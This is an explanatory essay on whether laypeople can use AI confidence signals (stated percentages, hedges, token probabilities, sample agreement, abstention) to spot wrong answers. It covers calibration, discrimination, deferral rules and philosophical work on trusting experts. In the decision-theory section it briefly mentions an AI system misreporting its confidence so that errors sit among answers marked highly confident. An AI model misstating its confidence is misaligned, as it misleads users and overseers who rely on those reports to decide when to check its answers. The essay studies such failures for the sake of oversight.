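# Can non-experts use AI uncertainty signals to catch errors in domains they cannot verify?

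## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

AI systems answer questions about medicine, law and science for people who mostly cannot judge the answers. Many of these systems can also produce an *uncertainty signal*, which is any output that indicates how likely an answer is to be wrong, such as a percentage, a hedging phrase, a highlighted word or a refusal to answer. If these signals work, people could use them to decide when to doubt answers they cannot check.

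Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a fever medicine to give a child who weighs 14 kilograms. The chatbot replies with a number of milligrams, marked "60% confident". The parent has no medical training and can't tell by looking at the number whether it is right. The parent could accept the answer and give the dose, reject it, look the dose up in the package leaflet, phone a pharmacist, or leave the question open and give nothing for now.

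The alternatives to accepting an AI's answer differ a good deal. On a yes-or-no question, a person who rejects the answer has in effect chosen the opposite one. A parent who rejects a dose has no dose, and if the 60% is accurate, the rejected number is still more likely to be right than any other. Reading the leaflet or asking the pharmacist takes time but brings in information from outside the chatbot. Leaving the question open is fine if the fever is mild. How useful a "60%" is therefore depends partly on what else the person can do, and experiments differ in what they allow. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, let lay participants follow links or search the web before accepting or rejecting an AI's answers to medical questions. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe a stricter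 design, in which participants may question the AI as they like but get no help from experts.

### What "cannot verify" means

A *non-expert*, in what follows, is a person who cannot tell from their own knowledge whether an answer in the domain is right. A cardiologist is a non-expert on tax law. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, which an experimenter has and the non-expert lacks. Bowman and colleagues stress that their non-experts understand the task and want to do it well. What they lack is some crucial skill or piece of knowledge, and so they have no straightforward way to be certain that any of their decisions is correct. (The design is called *sandwiching*, because the AI model's ability lies between that of the participants and that of the experts who score them.)

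Inability to verify comes in degrees. The parent with the leaflet cannot judge the dose from memory, but two minutes of reading may settle it. For other questions, reading is little help. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that highly skilled validators from outside the relevant field got 34% right, despite spending over 30 minutes per question on average with unrestricted web access. Experts who held or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%. Blind guessing yields 25%, and a person who knew one answer in eight and guessed the rest would score about 34%.

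Those figures are for people, and AI systems have since far surpassed them. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). On GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions, the top score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models (*GPQA Diamond*).

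These numbers should be compared with caution because the 34% and the 65% come from all 448 questions, and no fair human score exists for the Diamond subset. Vals AI explains that a question entered that subset only if the expert validators had answered it correctly and at most one of three non-experts had. This selection rule raises the experts' score on the subset and lowers the non-experts' score.

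Even so, the AI scores change what oversight would have to achieve. A system that scores 96.3% gets about seven of the 198 Diamond questions wrong, and a non-expert would have to find those seven among answers that all look equally plausible to them. Judging by the validators' results, half an hour of searching per question would not be enough. Any signal that identifies the errors would have to come from the system or from an expert.

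Experts can struggle too. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims in long AI-written research reports. Each specialist proposed questions in an area where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author, then chose the three resulting reports they felt surest about. They also knew that their full pay depended on hidden tests. They were right on 60.8% of the claims with known labels. The researchers had picked important and risky claims, so the figure probably understates how well specialists check ordinary ones. Still, asking an expert, the parent's safest option, can be a weak check when the material is long and time is short.

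The problem does not arise when a machine can check the answer, however hard the answer was to find. Examples include formal proofs and the open mathematics problems Epoch AI has collected, for which a program can evaluate a proposed solution.

### How systems produce uncertainty signals

The "60%" in the parent's case is *verbal confidence*, the confidence a model states in its output when asked, in words or as a number. One line of instruction is enough to get it. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) gives a typical one, which tells the model to read the question and "give your answer and corresponding confidence score". The method is so common because it needs only a single run and no access to the model's internals. But a language model generates the characters "60%" much as it generates the dose, one piece of text after another, and nothing in the procedure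 guarantees that answers given with "60%" confidence are right 60% of the time.

Hedging is verbal confidence without a number. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) isolates it with short stories, each followed by a question. The model should write that something *is* so if the story contains enough evidence to derive a yes or a no, and that it *might* be so otherwise. The study also asks for a score from 1 to 5 and treats "I don't know" as another way to express the same uncertainty. A hedge is harder for the reader to use than a score because "might" has no agreed value. The parent would have to guess whether it means 80% or 30%.

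A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it assigns a *token probability* to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string, but the product shrinks as answers get longer. Four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66, and ten give 0.35. Researchers therefore often take the geometric mean, which is 0.9 in both cases. Villavicencio and colleagues scored single words instead. They averaged the log probabilities of each word's tokens, converted the average back into a probability, and subtracted it from one. They shaded words with higher results a darker red.

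Token probabilities measure the likelihood of a wording, which can differ from the likelihood of a claim. For example, a model may split its probability between "210 mg" and "210 milligrams", which mean the same dose. *I-CALM* (2026) prefers verbal confidence partly because scores from token probabilities depend on how one combines them, and the phrasing and length of an answer can distort them. But in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), verbal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities corrected against actual results. Many commercial systems, however, do not give outsiders the access that token-based methods require.

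A fourth kind of signal is *agreement among repeated samples*. The developer puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and measures how much the answers differ. Because wording varies, the better methods first group answers by meaning. *Semantic entropy* then summarises the spread as −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. The entropy is 0 if ten samples all give the same dose, and 1 bit if five give one dose and five give another. The method needs only the model's text, but it multiplies the computation by the number of samples, as the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes. The entropy can also be 0 when the answer is wrong, because a model that has learned a wrong dose from its training data can repeat it in all ten samples.

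The last kind is *abstention*, where the system declines to answer. A developer can add this to any of the other signals by setting a threshold. The parent would have seen the dose with a threshold of 50%, but a refusal with one of 70%. Developers can also train a model to abstain. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes earlier work that took questions on which a model was uncertain, replaced the correct answers in the training data with "I don't know", and trained the model on the result. With abstention, the reader doesn't have to interpret a number, but someone else has chosen how much risk is acceptable, and the reader usually cannot see what level they chose.

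Laypeople can see percentages, hedges and refusals in the reply itself, but they see token probabilities and sample agreement only if a developer builds them into the interface. They can also check agreement themselves by asking a chatbot the same question several times and comparing the answers. Bowman and colleagues mention a version of this that non-clinicians might try first when they want medical advice from a model, which is to vary the prompt and accept only what the model says consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence. They add that this is not guaranteed to work.

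### Terms for the signal and for its use

Two properties decide whether a signal is any good, and a system can have one without the other.

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. A chatbot that marks a hundred answers about drug doses "60% confident" is calibrated at that level if sixty are correct and overconfident if forty are.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If the right dose has a higher confidence percentage than the wrong one in 80 of every 100 such pairs, and there are no ties, the AUROC is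 0.8.

Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time and prints "70%" beside every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, and the parent learns nothing about which doses to doubt. Suppose another chatbot prints "99%" beside every right answer and "98%" beside every wrong one. It is badly calibrated on the wrong answers, but anyone who knew the pattern could catch every error. A parent who sees only one answer and has never seen the pattern couldn't tell from the number whether that answer is wrong.

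The *Brier score* is a common score that responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. For a dose given with 60% confidence, the squared difference is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the dose is right and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it is wrong.

The remaining terms describe how the person responds to an answer. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong answer, as when the parent gives the wrong dose. *Underreliance* is rejecting a right one, as when the parent discards a correct dose because "60%" sounded low. A person can eliminate either error by ignoring the other, for example by rejecting every answer to avoid overreliance.

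For that reason, a result on overreliance alone is not very informative, and a more useful measure compares people's accuracy with the *deference baseline*, the accuracy they would get by always accepting the AI's answer. If the chatbot gives the correct dose in 90 of 100 cases, the baseline is 90%.

In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, exactly half of the AI answers were wrong by design, so the baseline of accepting every answer was 50%. Participants who saw no uncertainty signal accepted about 83% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones. Despite a lot of overreliance and a fair amount of underreliance, they got about 66% correct, comfortably above the baseline. If people behaved the same way towards an AI that was right nine times in ten, they would keep 83% of its right answers and overturn 48% of its wrong ones, for a total of about 79%, against 90% for someone who accepted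 everything. This calculation is not a prediction, since people might well trust a better system more. But an experiment that makes the AI wrong half the time gives participants far more chances to benefit from doubting it than a strong current system would on questions like GPQA's.

Whether uncertainty signals can help a non-expert catch errors is therefore two questions. The first is whether the signal carries information about error, so that low-confidence answers are wrong more often. The second is whether a non-expert can use that information to make better decisions than they would without it, and better decisions than they would by always accepting the answer. An informative signal does not guarantee better decisions. For example, a parent who gives every dose the chatbot names, regardless of the confidence percentage shown, gains nothing from even a perfect signal.

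## Theory: what a confidence report is worth to someone who cannot check the answer

Suppose an AI system answers 800 two-option questions and gets 640 right. A non-expert who can only guess at the questions has to decide what to do with each of the system's answers based only on the confidence printed beside it.

A *flat report* puts "80%" beside every answer. It is perfectly calibrated but does not help the reader find the 160 errors. A *split report* on the same answers puts "95%" beside 500 of them, of which 475 are right, and "55%" beside the other 300, of which 165 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but 135 of the 160 errors are among the answers marked "55%". The AUROC is 0.5 for the flat report and about 0.79 for the split report.

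The Brier score is 0.16 for the flat report and 0.1225 for the split one. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment on how people learn from AI confidence, uses two components of this score. *Reliability* measures calibration error and is 0 for both reports. *Resolution* measures how far the share of right answers in each group differs from the overall share. For the split report it is (500 × 0.15² + 300 × 0.25²) / 800 = 0.0375, which equals the difference between the two Brier scores.

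The paper also relies on a result David Blackwell published in 1951. If two reports are calibrated and one is a more spread-out version of the other with the same average, a reader who makes the best use of each does at least as well with the spread-out one, whatever their options and however bad each mistake would be. The 95s and 55s average out at 80, so the split report is never worse than the flat one. Whether it is better depends on what the reader can do about the 300 doubtful answers.

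### What to do with the doubtful answers

The table shows what happens if the reader keeps the 500 answers marked "95%" and treats the other 300 in different ways. The results for the guesses and the expert's answers are averages, so actual totals would vary a little.

| Treatment of the 300 answers marked "55%" | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept them | 640 | 160 | 0 |
| Replace them with coin flips | 625 | 175 | 0 |
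| Choose the opposite answer each time | 610 | 190 | 0 |
| Pass them to an expert who is right 95% of the time | 760 | 40 | 0 |
| Leave them open | 475 | 25 | 300 |

Replacing the doubtful answers with guesses makes things worse. The AI got 165 of the 300 right, and coin flips would get 150 right on average, so a reader who guesses loses an average of 15 right answers and has less than a 4% chance of beating the AI. This is true even though the warning was accurate and most of the errors were among the answers it flagged.

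The expert gets 285 of the 300 right, which brings the total to 760. The expert would also score 760 by answering all 800 questions, so the split report gives the same accuracy with 300 consultations instead of 800. With the flat report, the reader would have to choose 300 questions at random to send, and the total would be 685, which is 75 fewer right answers than with the split report.

Leaving the 300 questions open raises accuracy on the remaining answers from 80% to 95%, but the reader discards 165 right answers along with the 135 wrong ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to have no answer.

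The 25 confident errors remain in every row. They have the same 95% confidence rating as 475 correct answers, so a checker would have to check 20 answers on average to find one error, compared with about two in the low group. An expert who is right 95% of the time would also get 25 of those 500 questions wrong, so having the expert answer them afresh would not reduce the number of errors. A system that misreported its confidence could move more errors into the 95% group.

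### When overriding pays and when referral pays

If a reader overrides *n* answers on which the AI is right with probability *p* and the reader with probability *a*, the expected number of right answers changes by *n*(*a* − *p*). Overriding therefore helps only if *a* is greater than *p*.

Both probabilities refer only to the overridden answers. A reader who is right on 60% of the doubtful questions would add 15 right answers, for a total of 655, even though the AI is right on 80% overall. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) derives the general rule that following whoever is most likely to be right on the case at hand minimises errors. It extends a single-expert result from *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020).

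A reader who can only guess never meets this condition if the AI is calibrated and gives the answer it rates most likely. With *k* options, a guess is right 1/*k* of the time, and the AI's answer always has at least a 1/*k* probability of being right. The split report is therefore worth nothing to a guesser who must answer every question alone, despite its AUROC of 0.79.

Referral works differently because it brings in knowledge that the reader lacks. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is correct, *L* the loss from an error, and *r* the loss from a referral, and assume that the expert corrects any error. Accepting the answer has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*, so referral is better when (1 − *p*)*L* > *r*, or equivalently when *p* < 1 − *r*/*L*.

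If an error costs $100 and a consultation costs $10, the confidence threshold for referring an answer is 90%. An answer marked "55%" has an expected error cost of $45, so it is worth referring, while one marked "95%" has an expected error cost of only $5 and is not. The same formula applies to leaving a question open, with *r* as the cost of having no answer.

This is a form of a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty is 0.2 for rejecting an answer and 1 for an error, so one keeps answers whose probability of being correct is above 0.8. It also points out that once the probability is known to exceed 0.8, it makes no difference whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. A lay reader therefore needs to know only which side of the threshold an answer falls on.

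But the threshold depends on the reader's circumstances. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost that varies from case to case. A pharmacist is easier to reach at noon than at three in the morning, so the same "85%" might justify a call only at noon. An AI that refuses to answer below a fixed confidence level cannot adapt without information about those circumstances.

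The split report changes the decision only if the two groups fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If a consultation costs $10 and the expert is never wrong, this happens when an error costs between about $22 and $200. The reader should accept every answer if errors cost less than that, and refer every answer to the expert if they cost more. So when errors are very serious, even a good confidence report may not change what a careful person does.

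Experts also make mistakes. If the expert is right with probability *e* on the referred questions, referral pays when (*e* − *p*)*L* > *r*. At *e* = 0.95 and the costs above, the threshold for referral drops from 90% to 85%. Accepting all 800 answers would cost $16,000 in errors. Referring all of them would cost $8,000 in fees and $4,000 in errors. Referring only the 300 doubtful ones would cost $3,000 in fees and $4,000 in errors. That total of $7,000 is $5,000 less than the cost of referring everything, the best policy without the split report.

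Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive the same rule from a different model. A right decision adds 1 to the person's score, a wrong one subtracts β, and solving the task without the AI subtracts λ for the effort. A person who would solve the task correctly with probability *a* should accept the AI's answer when its confidence is at least *a* − λ/(1 + β). If solving takes no effort, this is the override condition. If *a* is 1, it is Chow's rule. Someone who guesses on two-option questions has an *a* of 0.5, so their threshold is never above 50%.

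The formula also implies that extra accuracy on doubtful answers may not help the reader. Raising accuracy in the low-confidence group from 55% to 65% would fix 30 answers, but the reader would send all 300 to the expert anyway. An AI that was less accurate overall but made fewer errors at high confidence could serve this reader better. Bansal and colleagues trained models to increase this kind of team payoff, with mixed results. On hospital mortality data, a linear model's expected payoff rose by 0.066, but the payoff computed from actual outcomes fell by 0.035.

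The model assumes that the person is equally accurate on every question. This is a strong assumption even for experts, since questions that are hard for an AI may also be hard for them. If the expert were right on only 60% of the doubtful questions, the total would be 655 instead of 760, which is lower than it would be without the consultations.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows how general this problem is. It considers two or more parties who each give calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no questions, and any fixed rule that turns those probabilities into one answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it does worse than the least accurate party in some situations. This is because a party's "95%" is correct on average but may be far off on the questions where another party disagrees. The rule can safely switch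 to a different party only when that party is completely certain, because a calibrated party who gives 100% is always right.

A guesser can avoid the theorem's bad cases by always following the AI, which is the choice the override condition leads to anyway. Someone who plans to refer answers to an expert can't use that strategy and needs to know how the expert and the AI perform on the same questions. Tests of routing on real data can provide this information, which is missing from separate calibration figures for the expert and the AI.

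### Calibration for people who know something themselves

Most theoretical work on AI advice concerns people with some knowledge of their own, and a perfectly calibrated AI can mislead them. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, study yes-or-no decisions in which a person forms their own confidence that "yes" is right and then sees the AI's. They argue that a rational person follows a *monotone* rule: higher confidence in "yes", whether the person's or the AI's, never makes the person less inclined to choose it.

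They then prove that in some situations every monotone rule is worse than the best possible rule, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true probability. The table shows a small case from their proof, with illustrative numbers. Each of the six filled cells gives the chance that "yes" is right, and all six are equally common.

| Person's own confidence in "yes" | AI confidence 40% | AI confidence 50% | AI confidence 80% |
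|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Each column averages to the AI's stated confidence, so the AI is calibrated. But a person with high confidence should choose "yes" when the AI is at 40%, "no" when it is at 50%, and "yes" again when it is at 80%. Hardly anyone would come up with that rule, though it would be right 80% of the time, compared with 70% for the best monotone rule. Calibration holds on average over everyone who sees "50%", but "yes" is the better choice for some of them and "no" for others.

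One remedy is *human-alignment*, the requirement that the chance that the right answer is "yes" never falls when the person's and the AI's confidence in "yes" both rise. If this holds perfectly, some monotone decision rule is optimal. A developer can approach human-alignment by calibrating the AI's confidence separately for each level of the person's confidence. This requires data on people's confidence and on the right answers.

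For someone with no private knowledge, the difficulty disappears, because the averages of 40%, 50% and 80% replace the table's three rows. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez note that when a decision rests on calibrated AI confidence alone, a simple threshold is optimal. Real non-experts may still have hunches. If the hunches are pure noise, alignment still holds and the best rule is to ignore them, but the theory doesn't guarantee that people will. Hunches based on a common misconception are worse, because the theory assumes that a person's confidence rises with the probability that the answer is correct.

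*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea with a card game. The 703 participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, and could revise the guess after seeing the AI's confidence. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three of the four groups, and the researchers changed its alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. When their first guess was the worse one, participants in the better-aligned groups switched to the better one more often, by at least 15 percentage points. Recalibrating the AI's confidence for the worst-aligned group gained only about two points.

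This supports the theory for people who have some evidence. It does not test the theory for people who can only guess, because every participant had seen 21 cards, while the AI in effect had information about only 13.

### Deliberately wrong confidence

If people misuse accurate confidence levels, inaccurate ones might lead them to better decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked online participants to date paintings, recognise cities, detect sarcasm and estimate incomes. Participants answered each question, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then change their answer. The "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

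People were right on 64% to 73% of the questions before seeing the advice, depending on the task, and on 74% to 77% afterwards. The advice was right on 78% to 90%, so they would have done better by accepting all of it. About half the time, they didn't move their answer at all.

The researchers fitted a model of this behaviour and used it to find a better display, which raises the stated confidence without changing the recommended answer. In a new experiment with 50 people per task, half of whom saw the raised numbers, accuracy improved on nearly all tasks. In a British replication on two tasks, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

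Overstated confidence helped because participants gave too little weight to advice that was better than their own judgment, and because they had no one else to ask. In the 800-question example, one version of the transformation would display "55%" as "90%" and "95%" as "99%". A reader who would otherwise flip a coin on the doubtful answers might now accept them, which raises the total from 625 to 640. But a reader with an expert on call and a threshold of 85% would stop referring anything, because even the doubtful answers would now be above the threshold, and their total would fall from 760 to 640. The AUROC would still be 0.79, because the order of the answers hasn't changed.

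The study by Vodrahalli and colleagues assumes a person who forms an answer first, does better than chance, and then keeps that answer too often. The tasks were ones the general public could attempt. Someone with no knowledge of the subject has no good first answer to defend, and if they already accept everything the AI says, inflating its confidence adds nothing. The researchers acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not currently suitable for practical use.

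*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports an experiment that distorted confidence in the opposite direction. 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time. One group saw cautious probabilities that understated the AI's accuracy, another saw well-calibrated ones, and a third saw only its classifications. When participants later judged new images without the AI, only the group that had seen cautious probabilities was better calibrated than before. Its calibration error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, but its accuracy improved no more than the other groups' did.

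These novices had first trained on 100 images with the right answers shown and were about 70% accurate on their own, so they were learning a skill. Overstated confidence can get people to follow good advice, and understated confidence can teach them to be less sure of themselves. Someone who can only guess, and is deciding which answers to refer for checking, wants neither effect. Accurate confidence is best for that decision, as long as the reader applies the right threshold to it.

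### What the information is worth, and how much of it people use

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a signal in a way that fits all these cases. The definition assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each signal occurs with each outcome. The value of signal *V* is *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅), where *R*(*V*) is the average payoff this decision-maker can get with the signal and *R*(∅) is the average payoff from the best single action applied to every case.

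For a guesser who must answer every question alone, the best single action is to accept everything, which gives 640 right answers. The best use of the split report also gives 640, so the report's value is zero. With the expert and the costs above, the best single action is to refer everything for $12,000. The split report lowers that cost to $7,000, so its value is $5,000. The value differs only because the reader has different options; the AI and the reader's knowledge are the same in both calculations.

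Guo and colleagues also define *complementary* value, which is what a signal adds to the information already contained in a person's decisions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Better benchmark scores are evidence that an AI's output is more valuable by itself, but its value for assistance usually depends on how it combines with what the human knows. For a person with no relevant knowledge, these two values are the same, so the more informative AI is also the more useful one.

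Equally accurate AI models can differ in how much they help people who already know something about the question. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, 421 people estimated house prices with one of two such models. One model used two features that the researchers had made unintelligible to participants, so it had more to add to their own judgment. It reduced their error by 6.24 percentage points, slightly more than the other model's 5.96.

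People can fail to use much of the information an AI gives them. Guo and colleagues reanalysed data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total available information value, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%, less than half of what the AI's predictions alone contained. These participants could at least watch the videos, so they had their own judgments to weigh against the AI's.

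*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes losses caused by relying on the AI too much or too little overall from losses caused by relying on it in the wrong cases. The same distinction applies to referring questions to an expert. A reader who refers the right number of questions, 300, but picks them at random gets 685 right instead of 760, losing 75 answers by referring the wrong ones. A reader who refers only doubtful questions but stops after 100 gets 680 right, losing 80 answers by relying on the AI too often. An experimenter who reported only total accuracy would miss that the first reader needs to pay attention to the confidence and the second needs a higher threshold.

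The 2024 framework assumes the human can make their own prediction about each case. It measures losses as a share of what an ideal decision-maker could gain by choosing case by case between the human's answer and the AI's. If the human's answers are coin flips and the only other information is calibrated confidence, that gain is zero, so the share is undefined. The framework becomes useful again for a non-expert if an outside expert's prediction replaces their own.

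These theories assume an ideal decision-maker who knows from the start what the confidence numbers mean, but a real reader has to learn this. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyses how hard that is over *T* decisions, measured by *regret*, the total payoff lost compared with using the best rule throughout. If people have |*H*| levels of confidence and the AI has |*B*|, then for any way of learning there are cases where regret grows at least in proportion to √(|*H*|·|*B*|·*T*). Under perfect alignment, a simple method keeps regret to the order of √(|*H*|·*T* log *T*), which does not depend on how many confidence levels the AI uses.

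A guesser has only one level of confidence, which should make learning easier still. But the proof assumes the person sees the right answer after every decision, whatever they decided. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the example of doctors who start an antibiotic before the laboratory results arrive and then see the results. The parent who gives a child the chatbot's dose usually doesn't find out what the right dose was. If the fever goes down, the dose may have been right, slightly too low, or unnecessary. After a hundred such answers, the parent still wouldn't know whether answers marked "95%" are right 95% of the time or 80%, and would have to rely on someone with an answer key to measure it.

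## Studies of how laypeople judge human experts

Long before chatbots, people relied on advice they could not check. Philosophers have asked when this is reasonable, and psychologists have tested which advisers people believe. Most of this work concerns human advisers, but the parent with the chatbot, like a patient with a doctor, cannot assess the advice directly and has to judge its source instead.

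### When it is rational to defer

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) asks how a layperson can be justified in believing something without having the evidence for it. He argues that a layperson has good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. This can be true even if the layperson has never looked into the claim, lacks the talent to do so, and wouldn't understand the expert's evidence. For example, Hardwig believes that relativity physics is correct, although he cannot read the books and articles that support it.

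He concludes that laypeople should usually not make up their own minds when experts have an opinion. They may raise objections, but only the expert can judge whether those objections are good. A patient who hears conflicting medical opinions should not make their own diagnosis, even after reading up on the problem. If the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend belief or, if that is impossible, accept that their choice has no rational basis. The calculation from the 800 questions led to similar advice for a reader who can only guess.

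Hardwig allows exceptions when the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He thinks such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself and will discover a colleague's bias.

The hard part for a layperson is knowing that the expert has good reasons. Hardwig concedes that a layperson's questions will expose only the more obvious quacks. A patient can ask other physicians about a cardiologist, but is then relying on those physicians. Scientists also rely on one another within their own fields. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it.

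Hardwig also holds that B's reasons are evidence only that A knows what they are talking about, not evidence for the claim. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues against this "no-evidence thesis". The calculations in the previous section don't fit it either, since in them a "95%" from a calibrated source raises the reader's own probability that the answer is right.

In Hardwig's formula, an expert either has good reasons or doesn't, with no degrees in between. An expert who says "60%" is reporting that their reasons are weak, and the layperson still needs grounds for believing that report.

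### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman resists Hardwig's description of a layperson's trust as "blind". He imagines a novice who hears two experts disagree and asks whether the novice can have good grounds for trusting one more than the other. He separates *esoteric* statements, whose truth the novice cannot assess from personal knowledge, from *exoteric* ones, whose truth the novice may be able to assess. For the parent, "The right dose is 210 mg" is esoteric, while "The leaflet gives a different number" is exoteric.

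Goldman lists five sources of evidence about an expert: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

A novice can seldom judge an expert's argument directly, because most of its premises take expertise to check. But the novice may notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other never replies, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are poor evidence of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. They are even weaker evidence with a chatbot, which can write just as fluently when it is wrong. A user with one chatbot also has no rival expert to compare it with, unless a second system argues the other side.

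**Agreement.** Ten experts who agree may be worth no more than one. Suppose an adviser's answer to a yes-no question has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. If a second adviser agrees, then, in a simplified version of Goldman's argument, this multiplies the odds by

P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong).

If the second adviser works independently and is also right 80% of the time, the factor is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds become 16 to 1, a chance of about 94%. If the second adviser is a disciple who repeats whatever the first one believes, both probabilities are 1 and the chance stays at 80%. It also stays at 80% if the second adviser follows the first one's errors as readily as their correct answers. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but objects that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate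 assumption and that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general.

The formula also applies when a parent asks a chatbot the same question twice. If the chatbot repeats right answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 60% of the time, a repeated answer multiplies the odds that it is right by 1.5, which raises an 80% chance of being right to about 86%. If the chatbot repeats wrong answers as often as right ones, a repeated answer leaves the odds unchanged. A different company's chatbot may give a more independent answer, but two models that learned from the same mistaken web pages can make the same mistake.

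**Appraisals.** A novice can use credentials and ratings issued by other experts without knowing the subject. For AI systems, test scores largely serve this purpose. A high score on GPQA is strong evidence that a system knows more science than the novice does, but it doesn't help the novice find the answers the system gets wrong.

**Interests.** Goldman cites a review of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A parent can easily learn who makes a chatbot and how the company earns money. That might justify caution about answers involving the company's own products. But when a parent asks for a dose of fever medicine, the company's interests are the same whether the chatbot's answer is right or wrong.

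Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence for judging the expert. He argues that novices can sometimes check past answers because a statement that only specialists can assess (an "esoteric" statement) can later become one that anyone can assess (an "exoteric" one). Today only specialists can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, a car owner who could not have identified the fault can see that the car runs after the repair. Problems that call for a repair or a cure usually have many possible answers, so repeated success is unlikely to be luck.

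Goldman extends this to medicine, provided that treated patients recover faster than untreated ones. A parent with one child has no untreated case for comparison. Track records are therefore weakest for answers that the person who asked can never check.

Goldman's list, which he doesn't present as complete, does not include an expert's own statement of doubt. Unlike credentials, interests and past accuracy, such a statement can differ from one answer to the next, which is what a person looking for errors needs. But "I'm 60% sure" is itself esoteric, because the parent understands the words but can't tell whether 60% is the right number.

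One reason to believe a human adviser who admits doubt is that the adviser may lose clients by doing so. It is unclear whether this reasoning applies to a chatbot, whose "60%" depends on how its developer trained it. For either kind of adviser, a better reason is a track record that includes stated confidence as well as answers, but the record must cover many cases. If an adviser's "95%" answers are right only 80% of the time, there is about a 7% chance that at least 19 of the next 20 will be right, so someone who saw all 20 outcomes could miss the overconfidence.

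### How people respond to confident advisers

Without a track record, people tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, called this the *confidence heuristic*. In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who gave the probability that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and, in the experiments that measured perceived knowledge, to think that adviser knew more. Wake Forest University (2001), where Stone worked on the experiments, reported that two thirds said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

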